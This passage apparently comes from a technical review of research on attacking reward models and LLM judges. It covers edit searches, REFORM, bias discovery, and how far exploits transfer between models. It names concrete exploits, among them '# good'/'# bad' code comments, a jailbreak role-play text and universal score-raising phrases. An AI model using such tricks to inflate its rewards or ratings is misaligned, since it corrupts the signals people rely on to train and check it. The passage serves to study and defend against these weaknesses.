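- makes 16 edited copies of each of the 16 versions it currently holds
- scores all 256 copies with the reward model
- keeps the 16 best versions for the next step, of which up to 8 can be unchanged from the previous one

The search can continue for 512 steps, so it may score about 131,000 versions of a single response. Keeping 16 versions makes the search less likely to get stuck, because an edit that gains little at first can still lead to a better one later.

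Tamber and colleagues tried three ways of proposing edits. The simplest inserts, deletes or swaps characters, and duplicates, deletes or swaps words. HotFlip, an older method, chooses token replacements by estimating how much each would change the reward model's score. It multiplies the model's gradient by the difference between the two tokens' embeddings, so it needs access to the model's parameters. The third uses a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, to propose replacements that fit the sentence.

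The results below are for a reward model that the researchers built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without adversarial training. The averages count each failed attack as 512 steps.

| Source of the edits | Needs gradients | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word changes | No | 93.3% | 97.9 |
| HotFlip | Yes | 95.3% | 93.8 |
| Masked language model | No | 99.3% | 48.6 |

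The most successful edits did not require gradients, so keeping a reward model's parameters secret would not have protected it. The researchers also inserted random, unrelated sentences into the chosen responses, which raised the score only 2.3% of the time. This result isn't directly comparable with the others because the test involved no search and used a different success criterion, counting any rise in score.

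These searches could make hundreds of edits and turn a response into nonsense, which may explain why they succeeded far more often than TextFooler did for Bukharin and colleagues. Tamber and colleagues assumed that a rejected response stays worse than the chosen one however much the search changes it, and did not check the quality of each edited response with a gold judgement.

This assumption is safe for random spelling errors, which hardly ever improve an answer. It is less safe for the masked language model, which can replace a wrong word with the right one. In an example from the same paper, on a model that ranks search results, the query asked whether caffeine is a narcotic and the original passage was about trees. After 113 replacements, the passage ranked first, but its second half mentioned coffee and rats that crave it. The passage was still a poor answer, but it was no longer wholly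 unrelated to the query. Some of the 99.3% may therefore be responses that deserved part of their higher score.

The size of the search also affects the result. In a separate test on a search-engine model, Tamber and colleagues compared their usual search with a smaller one that used 8 versions, 8 copies of each and at most 128 steps, and so scored a sixteenth as many texts. The smaller search made adversarial training look much more effective than the larger one did. Many laboratories could run even the larger search, since the HotFlip attack on one reward model took roughly 24 hours on a single GPU.

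Tamber and colleagues also tested whether larger models are harder to attack, using versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Attacks on the 3-billion version generally needed the most edits, and inserted sentences succeeded more often as the models grew. These results weaken Tiwari and colleagues' explanation that Skywork-7B resisted their attack because of its size, although the two studies used different kinds of reward model.

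### Steering a language model with the reward model's own scores

Edited text is often unreadable, and a policy in training may never write anything like it. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which searches for fluent responses that the reward model scores wrongly. REFORM generates text with a language model but uses the reward model to choose between likely next words.

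REFORM searches for two kinds of mistake: good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high. To find the first kind, it starts with a language model that has learned to write responses like the preferred ones in the training data. At each position, this model proposes its k most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each of these tokens added, and REFORM picks the token v that minimises

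r(x, y + v) − α · log π(v | x, y)

where y is the response so far, π is the language model and α controls the importance of fluency. The preprint's formula adds the second term instead of subtracting it, which would favour unlikely tokens and so contradict the stated purpose. The sign is probably a misprint.

The invented numbers below show one such choice, with α = 0.5.

| Next token | Reward so far | Probability | Value to minimise |
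|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.01 | 2.60 |

Token C has the lowest reward, but it is so unlikely that it would make the text awkward. REFORM picks B, which lowers the reward and still reads naturally. Choosing tokens this way throughout a response can produce a good answer that scores below the rejected one. In Pathmanathan and Huang's illustration, a refusal to explain how to make a bomb loses reward because some of its words are in capitals.

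REFORM reverses the procedure to find bad responses that score too high. Pathmanathan and Huang train a second language model on the same preferences with the labels swapped, so that it writes like the rejected responses. They then choose tokens that maximise the reward. This search produces the sort of exploit a policy could learn in RLHF.

REFORM needs a score for every candidate token, but it doesn't need gradients. With k = 10 candidates per token, a 200-token response takes 2,000 scores. Most of these scores are for unfinished responses, although reward models learn from complete ones. Pathmanathan and Huang concede that the partial scores are only an approximation, and they cite earlier work in which it worked well enough. Because REFORM considers only likely tokens, it can't find the kind of gibberish that TOMPA produces.

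Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models they built from Mistral 7B with two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They compared it with random edits and with a method that asks a language model to change attributes from a list. Gemini, a general language model, checked whether each generated response was good or bad as intended. REFORM was clearly better at finding good responses that scored too low, but it had no clear advantage at finding bad responses that scored too high, because the two simpler methods also worked. Its benefit for finding exploits is therefore less certain than its overall results suggest. The researchers also sampled only once per test example to save money, so repeated attempts might change the comparison.

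REFORM outputs examples of the reward model's failures but doesn't explain what they have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang list this as a limitation, since someone still has to study the examples to work out why the model failed.

### Naming a bias and testing it

Other searches start with a language model describing a bias that the reward model might have, such as a preference for formal language. The language model then rewrites responses to have more or less of the preferred feature. If the reward model's scores change as predicted, the bias is probably real. Researchers call the original and rewritten responses a counterfactual pair because they should differ only in the feature being tested.

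He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, apply this method to reward models that output a single number. They ask a language model, the explainer, which behaviours might account for the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. For each behaviour, another language model rewrites both responses. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the score. They then train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests.

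For each of three reward models, the trained explainers wrote three explanations per pair for 300 new pairs of responses. Between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o, which had no such training, reached 35% to 38%. An earlier method that chose from a fixed list of attributes reached 19% to 23%. If every rewrite moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. More than half of the trained explainers' explanations still failed at least one test, so a plausible explanation needs checking before anyone relies on it.

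To look for biases, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, discarded those that failed the tests and grouped the rest. They identified six candidate biases: padding, polished language, repetition of the user's own details, mention of loosely related topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. In their example of polished language, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The content is the same, so the second version should not score higher.

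Not every named preference is a bias. RM-Mistral-7B also favoured direct answers and explanations in ordered steps, which often make a response better. A precise statement of uncertainty is useful too when the numbers have a basis, but in He and colleagues' example, the rewritten answer claims 80–90% confidence, which nothing in the prompt supports. The counterfactual test shows only that a feature affects the score. Someone still has to decide whether it should, and He and colleagues used a language model to help.

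*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in LLM judges, which can explain their verdicts. It starts with a list of seven known biases. A larger language model, the teacher, rewrites rejected responses to contain one of these biases, and the judge compares each rewritten response with the better response. When the judge picks the wrong one, it has to explain its choice and then expand on the explanation. The teacher reads these explanations and names any new biases it finds.

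Each new bias is then tested on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs with objectively correct answers. The teacher adds the bias to every wrong response, and if the judge's error rate rises at all, the bias is added to the list. The next round starts from the longer list, and there are at most four rounds.

Lai and colleagues tested seven judges and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. The accepted biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. This figure is probably too high, because it includes only biases that passed the test and comes from the same data the researchers used to select them. A bias with no real effect could pass by raising the error rate slightly by chance, perhaps almost half the time.

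The acceptance rule also makes judges harder to compare. The smallest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had the most biases, at 48, and Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger models have fewer. But this judge erred on 48.6% of the original pairs, hardly better than guessing, so chance may account for many of its biases.

Length is another possible explanation, because the rewritten responses were longer than the originals and many judges favour long answers. Lai and colleagues tested this on another benchmark by cutting the rewritten responses back to the length of the originals. Rewriting had raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and the cuts lowered it to 27.9%. For a Mistral judge, the figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. They emphasise that the error rates stayed above their original levels, but the cuts removed most of the increase. Either length caused much of the effect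 or the cuts also removed the biased passages, and the test doesn't show which.

Rewriting can accidentally correct a wrong answer, in which case the judge would be right to prefer the rewritten response. In a further check by another language model, 8.5% of the rewritten responses matched the correct answer, compared with 6.6% of the originals. This difference is too small to explain the average rise in errors.

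He and colleagues also describe a search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), in which language models repeatedly propose and test biases. All of these methods can find only biases that a language model can describe and write into a response, so they are unlikely to find strings like TOMPA's.

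## How far exploits carry over from one model to another

An attack such as Adv-RM or TOMPA finds exploits for one reward model. If most of those exploits also worked on other models, developers could collect exploits once and test every new model with the same set. To check this, some researchers give many models the same flawed responses and compare where each model fails. Others find exploits on a source model and replay them on a target model.

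The first kind of test has no source model. When Liu and colleagues built the professional part of RewardHackBench, GPT-5-mini worked from a description of each flaw, not from any reward model's scores. The results therefore show how often different models make the same kind of mistake, but not how well an exploit optimised against one model works on another.

### Opposite weaknesses behind similar averages

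RewardHackBench has 13 patterns, each with its own type of flaw. Eight cover law, policy and compliance. The other five consist of 419 general pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark for models that judge whether a response follows instructions.

Two of the eight reward models, InternLM2-1.8B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, preferred the good response at similar rates overall (70.0% and 74.2% of pairs) but failed on different patterns. When the flawed response cited American court cases that don't exist, InternLM2 preferred the good response in 93.6% of pairs and GRM in only 43.6%. When the flawed response followed an altered version of the user's instruction, InternLM2 preferred the good response in 45.7% of pairs and GRM in 93.5%.

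These percentages also limit how many exploits the two models can share. In the test split's 62 pairs with invented court cases, the flawed response won 35 times on GRM and 4 times on InternLM2, so at most 4 of GRM's 35 exploits (11%) could also have worked on InternLM2. In the 92 pairs with altered instructions, the flawed response won 50 times on InternLM2 and 6 times on GRM, so at most 6 of InternLM2's 50 exploits (12%) could also have worked on GRM. The limits apply in one direction only, since all 4 of the invented-case exploits that worked on InternLM2 may also have worked on GRM.

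GRM may have failed on invented court cases partly because it favoured the flawed responses' extra length as well as their citations. Flawed and good responses have almost the same average length across RewardHackBench's professional part, but not in this pattern. Among the 18 pairs that Liu and colleagues set aside for training, the flawed responses were about 36 tokens longer on average, by GRM's tokenizer.

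Some models share weaknesses. Across the 13 patterns, the scores of RM-Mistral-7B and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B have a correlation of 0.93, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results. The correlation is 0.21 between RM-Mistral and GRM, and −0.28 between InternLM2-1.8B and GRM. Someone who knew RM-Mistral's weak patterns could therefore predict FsfairX's quite well, but not GRM's.

The averages can also mislead about how models compare on individual patterns. In Liu and colleagues' results, the largest model, InternLM2-20B, has a lower average than the Skywork models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but it beat each of them on six patterns, lost on five and tied on two. Heavy losses on the two off-topic patterns, which contain 226 of the 967 test pairs, pull its average down. Liu and colleagues nonetheless write that it did worse than both Skywork models on most patterns.

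### Flaws that most reward models miss

The table shows how often the flawed response scored at least as high as the good one, for five of the 13 patterns.

| Flaw in the response | Best model | Worst model | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses who has to prove the case | 0% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Cites invented court cases | 1.6% | 66.1% | 23.2% |
| Follows an altered instruction | 4.3% | 56.5% | 32.3% |
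| Omits one element of a legal test | 21.4% | 54.3% | 38.0% |
| Omits necessary caveats | 22.9% | 78.6% | 40.0% |

The last two flaws worked on every model at least a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues also used separate training pairs to identify each model's three or four weakest professional patterns, and both flaws were on the list for all eight models. Both leave something out of the response. A reversed burden of proof adds a false statement, and it worked only on the two smallest models. Reward models may penalise visible errors more readily than missing sentences, although five patterns are too few to establish this.

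Two models that do badly on the same pattern may still fail on different pairs, but some overlap is certain if their failure rates are high enough. Of the 70 responses without caveats, 55 won on GRM and 42 on FsfairX, so at least 27 must have won on both. At least 64% of the exploits in this pattern that worked on FsfairX therefore also worked on GRM. The two InternLM2 models failed on 18 and 16 of the same 70 pairs, so their overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 16.

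### Edits that affect every model or only some

reWordBench gives a similar picture with a different kind of test. Wu and colleagues applied its 28 transformations to items from RewardBench and ran them on seven scalar reward models and three language models trained to pick the better of two responses. The three resemble LLM judges but have special training for the task, so the table lists them separately. It shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost. A negative number means that a model became more accurate.

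| Transformation | Seven scalar reward models | Three trained judges |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct code "bad" and faulty code "good" | 40 to 86 | 35 to 76 |
| Append the other program after each program | 31 to 78 | 17 to 49 |
| Encode the prompt by shifting each letter two places | 7 to 73 | 15 to 25 |
| Put the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 3 to 43 | 5 to 14 |
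| Add a particular jailbreak text to the prompt | −8 to 55 | −4 to 82 |
| Add a random Twitter handle | −9 to 2 | 0 |

The labels in the first row worked on every model. Wu and colleagues took pairs of Python programs and added the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct one and "# good" to each line of the faulty one. Comments don't affect what a program does, yet eight of the ten models then chose the correct program less than half the time. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's from 93% to 22%. These two models were wrong on about 90% and 78% of the pairs, so they must have both been wrong on at least 68% of them.

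In a control where both programs had "# bad" on every line, accuracy fell by 6 points or less, or rose, for eight of the ten models. The labels therefore lowered accuracy mainly when they differed between the two programs, which rules out the simplest explanation, that any added comment confuses the models. The test with differing labels still combines two effects, since the comments may lower the correct program's score and raise the faulty one's. A policy in training could praise its own code but couldn't add "# bad" to a competing answer, so the drops in that test probably overstate what it could gain.

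Appending the other program also affected all ten models, but in different ways. Every program in the set ends in a return statement, so code added after it never runs. Four models had accuracies between 47% and 50%, as if they could no longer tell the two texts apart. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell to 15% and 13%, far below chance, which would happen if their scores depended mostly on the last program in the text.

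The effects of the jailbreak text in the fifth row varied much more from model to model. The text is an instruction to play an amoral character who never refuses a request, and the test measures whether a reward model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Accuracy fell from 87% to 32% for InternLM2-20B and from 91% to 8% for the trained judge Self-taught-evaluator-70B. Another trained judge, Skywork-Critic-8B, improved from 91% to 96%. Of two scalar models from the same developer, GRM-Llama3-8B lost 31 points and the smaller GRM-Llama3.2-3B lost 1, so testing only the smaller one would have missed the larger one's weakness.

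The jailbreak texts change the prompt, which a policy doesn't control during RLHF. They matter more when a reward model filters live conversations, because users write those prompts.

The transformations also change which reward model ranks first. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original items was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 transformations. Developers who choose a reward model by its score on the standard benchmark may therefore pick one that another model outperforms on most kinds of altered input.

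### Different blind spots in two process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues similarly compared two process reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They built a test set, PRM-BiasBench, by using GPT-4o to alter the questions or solutions in ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people had marked the errors. Four of the eight types of alteration, such as rephrasing, leave the reasoning intact. Both models passed this part of the test, with scores falling by no more than 0.04 on average.

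The other four changes should lower the score a great deal. The table shows the average change for each model.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Skywork reliably penalises a solution to the wrong question while Qwen misses the mismatch, and that Qwen detects some unfounded assumptions that Skywork misses. The averages support only part of this. For unrelated questions, Qwen's scores fell further than Skywork's on average. The paper also describes a peak in Skywork's results at a fall of about 0.8, but the average fall was 0.20, so no more than a quarter of the solutions can have dropped that far unless others rose. Qwen reacted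 more strongly than Skywork to every change except the deleted question, three of the four.

The two models' scores also measure different things, so the sizes of the falls aren't directly comparable. Nor do the averages give an attack success rate. A fall of 0.07 is small, but the model still scores the corrupted version below the original.

Three of the four changes alter the question, so a policy couldn't make them. It could make the fourth, which adds an unfounded assumption. In one example, a solution about remainders assumes without justification that two numbers are both greater than 20. The large gap between the models on this change (−0.78 for Qwen, −0.15 for Skywork) suggests that a policy trained against Skywork would lose much less by adding such assumptions than one trained against Qwen.

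None of this tests whether an exploit found on one process reward model also works on the other. In their gradient attack, Tiwari and colleagues replayed each string only on new problems for the same reward model, which tests transfer between problems.

### Replaying Adv-RM's exploits

Bukharin and colleagues took the responses that Adv-RM had found to exploit each of three scalar reward models and tried them on the other two. They report some weak transfer involving Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and none between the two Nemotron models.

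This fits with the exploits taking a different form on each model, such as repeated prompts on Skywork and missing punctuation on Nemotron-340B. But the attack's design would have reduced transfer to one of the models anyway.

Adv-RM trains its attacker to score low on a second reward model. In two of the three attacks, the second model was Nemotron-70B, which was also one of the targets in the transfer test. The table shows which combinations this affects.

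| Exploits found on | Second reward model | Target: Skywork | Target: Nemotron-70B | Target: Nemotron-340B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Nemotron-70B | – | Biased against transfer | No direct bias |
| Nemotron-70B | An in-house model | No direct bias | – | No direct bias |
| Nemotron-340B | Nemotron-70B | No direct bias | Biased against transfer | – |

The two tests on Nemotron-70B therefore say almost nothing about how well it resists exploits from elsewhere.

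A worked example shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose that ordinary responses have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on both reward models, and that the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. With λ = 10, the weighted difference R₁ − 10·R₂ has a standard deviation of

√(1 + 100 − 2 · 10 · 0.5) ≈ 9.5

Adv-RM's filter keeps a response only if its weighted difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average, which here means above 18.7. A response that scores 1 on the model under test passes only if it scores below −1.77 on the second model. If scores are normally distributed, about 4% of ordinary responses score that low, so such an exploit will beat a random ordinary response on the second model less than 4% of the time. The transfer rate would be close to zero even if the second model shared many of the first model's weaknesses.

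The finding that no exploits transferred between the Nemotron models is based on two combinations, and one of them has this bias. The other combination replayed Nemotron-70B's exploits on Nemotron-340B, and the attack that found those exploits used an in-house model as the second model. If that model resembles Nemotron-340B, which NVIDIA also developed, this attack may also have avoided exploits that the two Nemotron models share.

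A fairer test would keep the second reward model out of the targets. For example, the in-house model could have served as the second model in all three attacks. Testers could also replay the simple patterns by hand, since repeating a prompt or removing the punctuation from an answer requires no search.

The exploits are real despite the bias. In the synthetic experiments, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training examples, yet the attacker learned to write responses that one scored highly and the other scored very low. So exploits can fail to carry over even between models trained in almost the same way. But because Adv-RM selects for such cases, its results can't show how common they are.

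### Universal phrases that work on several LLM judges

The clearest case of successful replay comes from LLM judges. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a short phrase that would raise any text's score when added to the end. Anyone can copy and reuse a universal phrase, whereas Adv-RM has to write a new response for every prompt.

They searched on FlanT5-xl, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, and then tried the phrases on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. In one version of the task, the judge gave each text a score, for example from 1 to 5. Where they had access to the judge's probabilities, they used the average

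score = Σₖ k · P(k)

where P(k) is the probability that the judge assigns to score k. If a judge gives 3 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.2, the score is 3.7. This helps the search, because a word can raise the average slightly even when the most likely score stays the same.

The search builds the phrase one word at a time. At each step, it tries adding each word from an English word list to the end of the phrase and keeps the one that gives the highest average score over a set of training texts. Raina and colleagues trained on only 40 summaries of articles and 24 replies from conversations, and tested each phrase on passages and conversations outside the training set. This simple search worked better than Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which they also tried.

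The table shows FlanT5-xl's average scores with and without an added four-word phrase. A separate search was run for each quality that the judge rated.

| Texts and quality rated | Score without the phrase | Score with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| Replies, overall quality | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 |

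Raina and colleagues measured how well the phrase worked on other judges by adding it to one candidate at a time and checking that candidate's rank among the unchanged ones. Each article had 16 summaries and each conversation had 6 replies. A phrase with no effect would leave the average rank near 8.5 for summaries and 3.5 for replies, while a phrase that always worked would bring it to 1.

The phrases for conversational replies carried over well to nearly all of the judges, and every judge was very vulnerable when rating continuity. The results for summaries were mixed. Phrases aimed at overall quality also worked less well on the more powerful judges. The paper's abstract describes transferred phrases that produce the maximum score whatever the text, which is true of the best cases but not of every combination.

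Each added word improved the attack on FlanT5-xl, the source model, but GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to the shorter phrases. Raina and colleagues suggest that the later words may fit peculiarities of the source model. If so, an attacker who wants an exploit to transfer should stop searching before the exploit reaches its highest score on the source model.

Some of the judges were already poor, which makes their failures less informative. Mistral-7B's overall scores for summaries had a correlation of only 0.10 with human rankings. But this doesn't explain the results for continuity, because GPT-3.5's continuity ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with human rankings and the phrases still worked on it. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the experiment shows that such transfer can happen, but not how often it happens with current judges.

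The studies differ in too many other ways to support the conclusion that exploits carry over between LLM judges but not between scalar reward models. Raina and colleagues required each phrase to work on many texts, which rules out exploits that depend on the details of one response. Adv-RM has no such requirement, and it also penalises exploits that work on its second reward model. The "good" and "bad" comments in reWordBench worked on all seven scalar models, so scalar models can share exploits too. Like the universal phrases, these comments are short additions that anyone can attach to almost any answer of the right kind.

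It also matters whether the judge scores one text or compares two. Raina and colleagues also had FlanT5-xl compare pairs of texts, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first position. An unchanged text won 50% of these comparisons on average, and adding a four-word phrase raised this only to between 51% and 57%, depending on the quality rated. Raina and colleagues think the search for a phrase is harder here because the phrase has to beat every possible rival text. Because these phrases did so little on the source model, they tested only the phrases for single scores on the other judges. They did not test whether a stronger search would find phrases that carry over between judges in pairwise comparisons.

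## Why exploits carry over only in part

In reWordBench, adding comments that label code as good or bad lowered the accuracy of every model tested. But Bukharin and colleagues saw little or no transfer when they replayed Adv-RM's exploits on other reward models. Both results make sense if reward models share some mistakes but also make some that are specific to one model.

### A model with shared and private errors

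The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that reward model i gives a response y the score

R_i(y) = q(y) + s(y) + p_i(y)

Here q is the response's true quality, s is an error shared by all the reward models, and p_i is an error specific to model i. We compare only responses of equal quality, and we assume that among these the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, with variance σ_s² for the shared error and σ_p² for each private one.

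A response's inflation is the amount by which its score exceeds its quality. It equals s + p_A on the source model A and s + p_B on the target model B. A tester who finds a response with inflation e on A knows the sum of s and p_A but not how much each contributes. On average they contribute in proportion to their variances. B's private error averages 0, because the search on A had no influence on it. The expected inflation on B is therefore

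E[ s + p_B | s + p_A = e ] = e · σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_p²)

Suppose the scoring errors of reward models A and B each have a shared part with variance 1 and a private part with variance 3. If a bad response's score on A is inflated by 4 points, its expected inflation on B is 4 · 1/(1 + 3) = 1 point. The other 3 points come, on average, from A's private error. If the response needs 2 points of inflation to outrank the good answer, it succeeds on A but usually fails on B.

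Replaying A's exploit on B sometimes works, because B has a private error too. B's inflation varies around 1 with a standard deviation of √3.75 ≈ 1.94, so it exceeds 2 about 30% of the time. A random response of the same quality would exceed 2 on B about 16% of the time, so replaying A's exploit is better than guessing, though much worse than searching on B.

### What a harder search finds

Suppose the tester samples n responses of equal quality and keeps the one that A scores highest. The table shows that response's average inflation in the same model.

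| Responses searched | Inflation on A | Part private to A | Expected inflation on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

A harder search selects more private error, so the gap between the two models widens from 2.3 to 5.8 points. But it also selects more shared error, so the chance that the winner exceeds 2 on B rises from about 26% to 49%. If errors behaved like this, testers who wanted transferable exploits would do best to search as hard as they could.

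The universal phrases for LLM judges don't always fit this prediction, since the shorter ones worked better on GPT-3.5. The later words in the longer phrases may have added private error and lost some of the shared error.

### Searching for disagreement

Adv-RM's objective subtracts λ times a second model's score. In the terms of the model above, the attacker maximises

R_A − λ · R_B = (1 − λ) · (q + s) + p_A − λ · p_B

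Quality and shared error enter the objective only as a sum, so it weights them equally. With λ = 1, both cancel and only private errors remain. With λ = 10, each point of quality or shared error lowers the objective by 9 points. The attack therefore misses shared errors and finds responses with a high private error on A or a low one on B.

Such exploits should also transfer poorly to a third model. If a response has inflation a on A and b on B, its expected inflation on any other model is

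(a + b) · σ_s² / (2σ_s² + σ_p²)

which is (a + b) / 5 with the variances used here. An exploit with an inflation of 4 on A has an expected inflation of 1 on a third model if nobody has checked its score on B. If the search chose it because B's inflation was −4, the expected value is 0, and it does no better than a random response.

To find shared errors, a tester could instead search for responses that score highly on the average of several models. Averaging five models leaves the shared variance at 1 and cuts the private variance to 3/5. An inflation of 4 on the average then predicts an inflation of 2.5 (4 / 1.6) on a sixth model, enough to outrank the good answer. Averaging preserves shared errors, which is a weakness when developers train against the average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that a shared error raises the ensemble's mean without making its members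 disagree.

### When errors are not normal

The model uses one pair of variances for all responses, including the strange ones that a search produces. If one response in 1,000 also contained a glitch that added 20 points to A's score and nothing to any other model's, a search over 10 responses would probably miss it. A search over 10,000 would find about ten such responses and pick the one with the highest score on A, which would have an inflation of about 23 on A but only 0.8 on B. Without the glitches, the same search would reach an inflation of 1.9 on B. Rare errors unique to one model can thus make exploits from a larger search transfer less well.

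Rare errors that the models share would make exploits more likely to carry over. If all the models overrate some unusual kind of response, a hard search on one of them will find an exploit that works on the rest.

The frequency of extreme errors therefore matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are more common. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails. That result concerns each model's total error and doesn't show whether different reward models share the extreme part of it.

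### Models from the same pretraining run

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct measurements of shared and private error in reward models. The researchers pretrained five versions of T5, an older language model, at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same preference data with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, all with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

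One task was to summarise Reddit posts. A policy wrote n summaries of each post, one reward model selected the summary it scored highest, and the other reward models scored that summary. The table gives the average rise in score over an unselected summary for the largest models, calculated from Eisenstein and colleagues' results.

| Scored by | Best of 2 | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
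| The model that chose | 0.64 | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 0.49 | 1.13 | 1.68 |

In all three columns, scores from models with other pretraining runs rose 76% as much as the score of the model used for selection. The simple model predicts both this constant share and the growing gap in points, from 0.15 to 0.53. At best-of-64, the fine-tuning seed accounts for about 11% of the rise and the pretraining seed for another 13%. Changing only the pretraining seed therefore produced at least as much private error as changing the fine-tuning seed.

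The remaining 76% partly reflects differences in the quality of the summaries, since a better summary should score higher on every model. The experiment therefore gives only an upper limit on the shared error.

The share also doesn't stay constant under stronger optimisation. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with RLHF, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policies' summaries. Agreement fell most with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between models from different pretraining runs. As the summaries became less like the training data, errors specific to each reward model mattered more.

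Even reward models from different pretraining runs shared some errors. The researchers trained policies against five such models and against their average. On the summarising task, training against the average made summaries twice as long as before, and training against the individual models also made them much longer. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. All the reward models had learned this weak pattern, and training the policies amplified it.

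On a task about helpful conversation, policies trained against the average of five reward models, or against any of three of the individual models, came to use lists in roughly half of their answers. Lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data, so the labels didn't directly favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way when responses are far from their training data. Policies trained against the other two models used fewer lists, so most but not all of the models shared this error.

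### Base models and preference data

Most developers start from a published language model instead of pretraining their own, so many reward models share a base. In the one-token search by Christian and colleagues, the choice between a Llama and a Gemma base explained about 27% of the variance in how differently the ten reward models ranked the tokens. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, one Gemma-based model preferred variations of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, preferred "Freedom".

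*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 54 versions of the question and to word lists that psychologists had sorted by theme. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The base models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before reward-model training.

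The researchers also trained their own reward models from both bases, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but did not close the gap between Qwen-based models and the other two. Two public models trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

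A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" isn't an exploit, since neither answer is clearly better. The experiment shows that preference training can leave some of the base model's influence, so models with the same base would share some errors. It did not test whether exploits transfer more often within a family than between families.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, and this held when the researchers grouped the models by training data. A policy built on the same base model as its reward model could exploit this bias to gain a little reward without writing better answers.

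Reward models built on the same base model can still score the same response differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a frozen copy of Gemma and the same preference data, and differed only in their separately trained final layers, which produce the score. The variance of the ten scores for a response was above 4 on average. Some of this variance may be harmless, because Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between a model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues added a loss term to keep each model's scores centred near zero.

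Preference data can also cause reward models with different base models to share errors. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) measured how short prefixes changed models' preferences. The base models reacted differently to the prefixes, but after training on preference data, the reward models reacted similarly. This seems to conflict with the persistent gap between Llama and Gemma. One possible explanation is that the preference data contained a strong pattern related to the prefixes but little about one-word answers, so training left the base model's influence on those answers in place.

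The answers in public preference datasets often come from the same few model families. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that Llama, Qwen and Gemma are heavily represented in several of these datasets, and suggests that reward models trained on this data may reward a familiar style instead of quality.

### Errors that LLM judges share

Researchers have studied correlated errors more often in general language models than in scalar reward models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Pairs agreed more often if they shared a developer or an architecture, or if both models were accurate.

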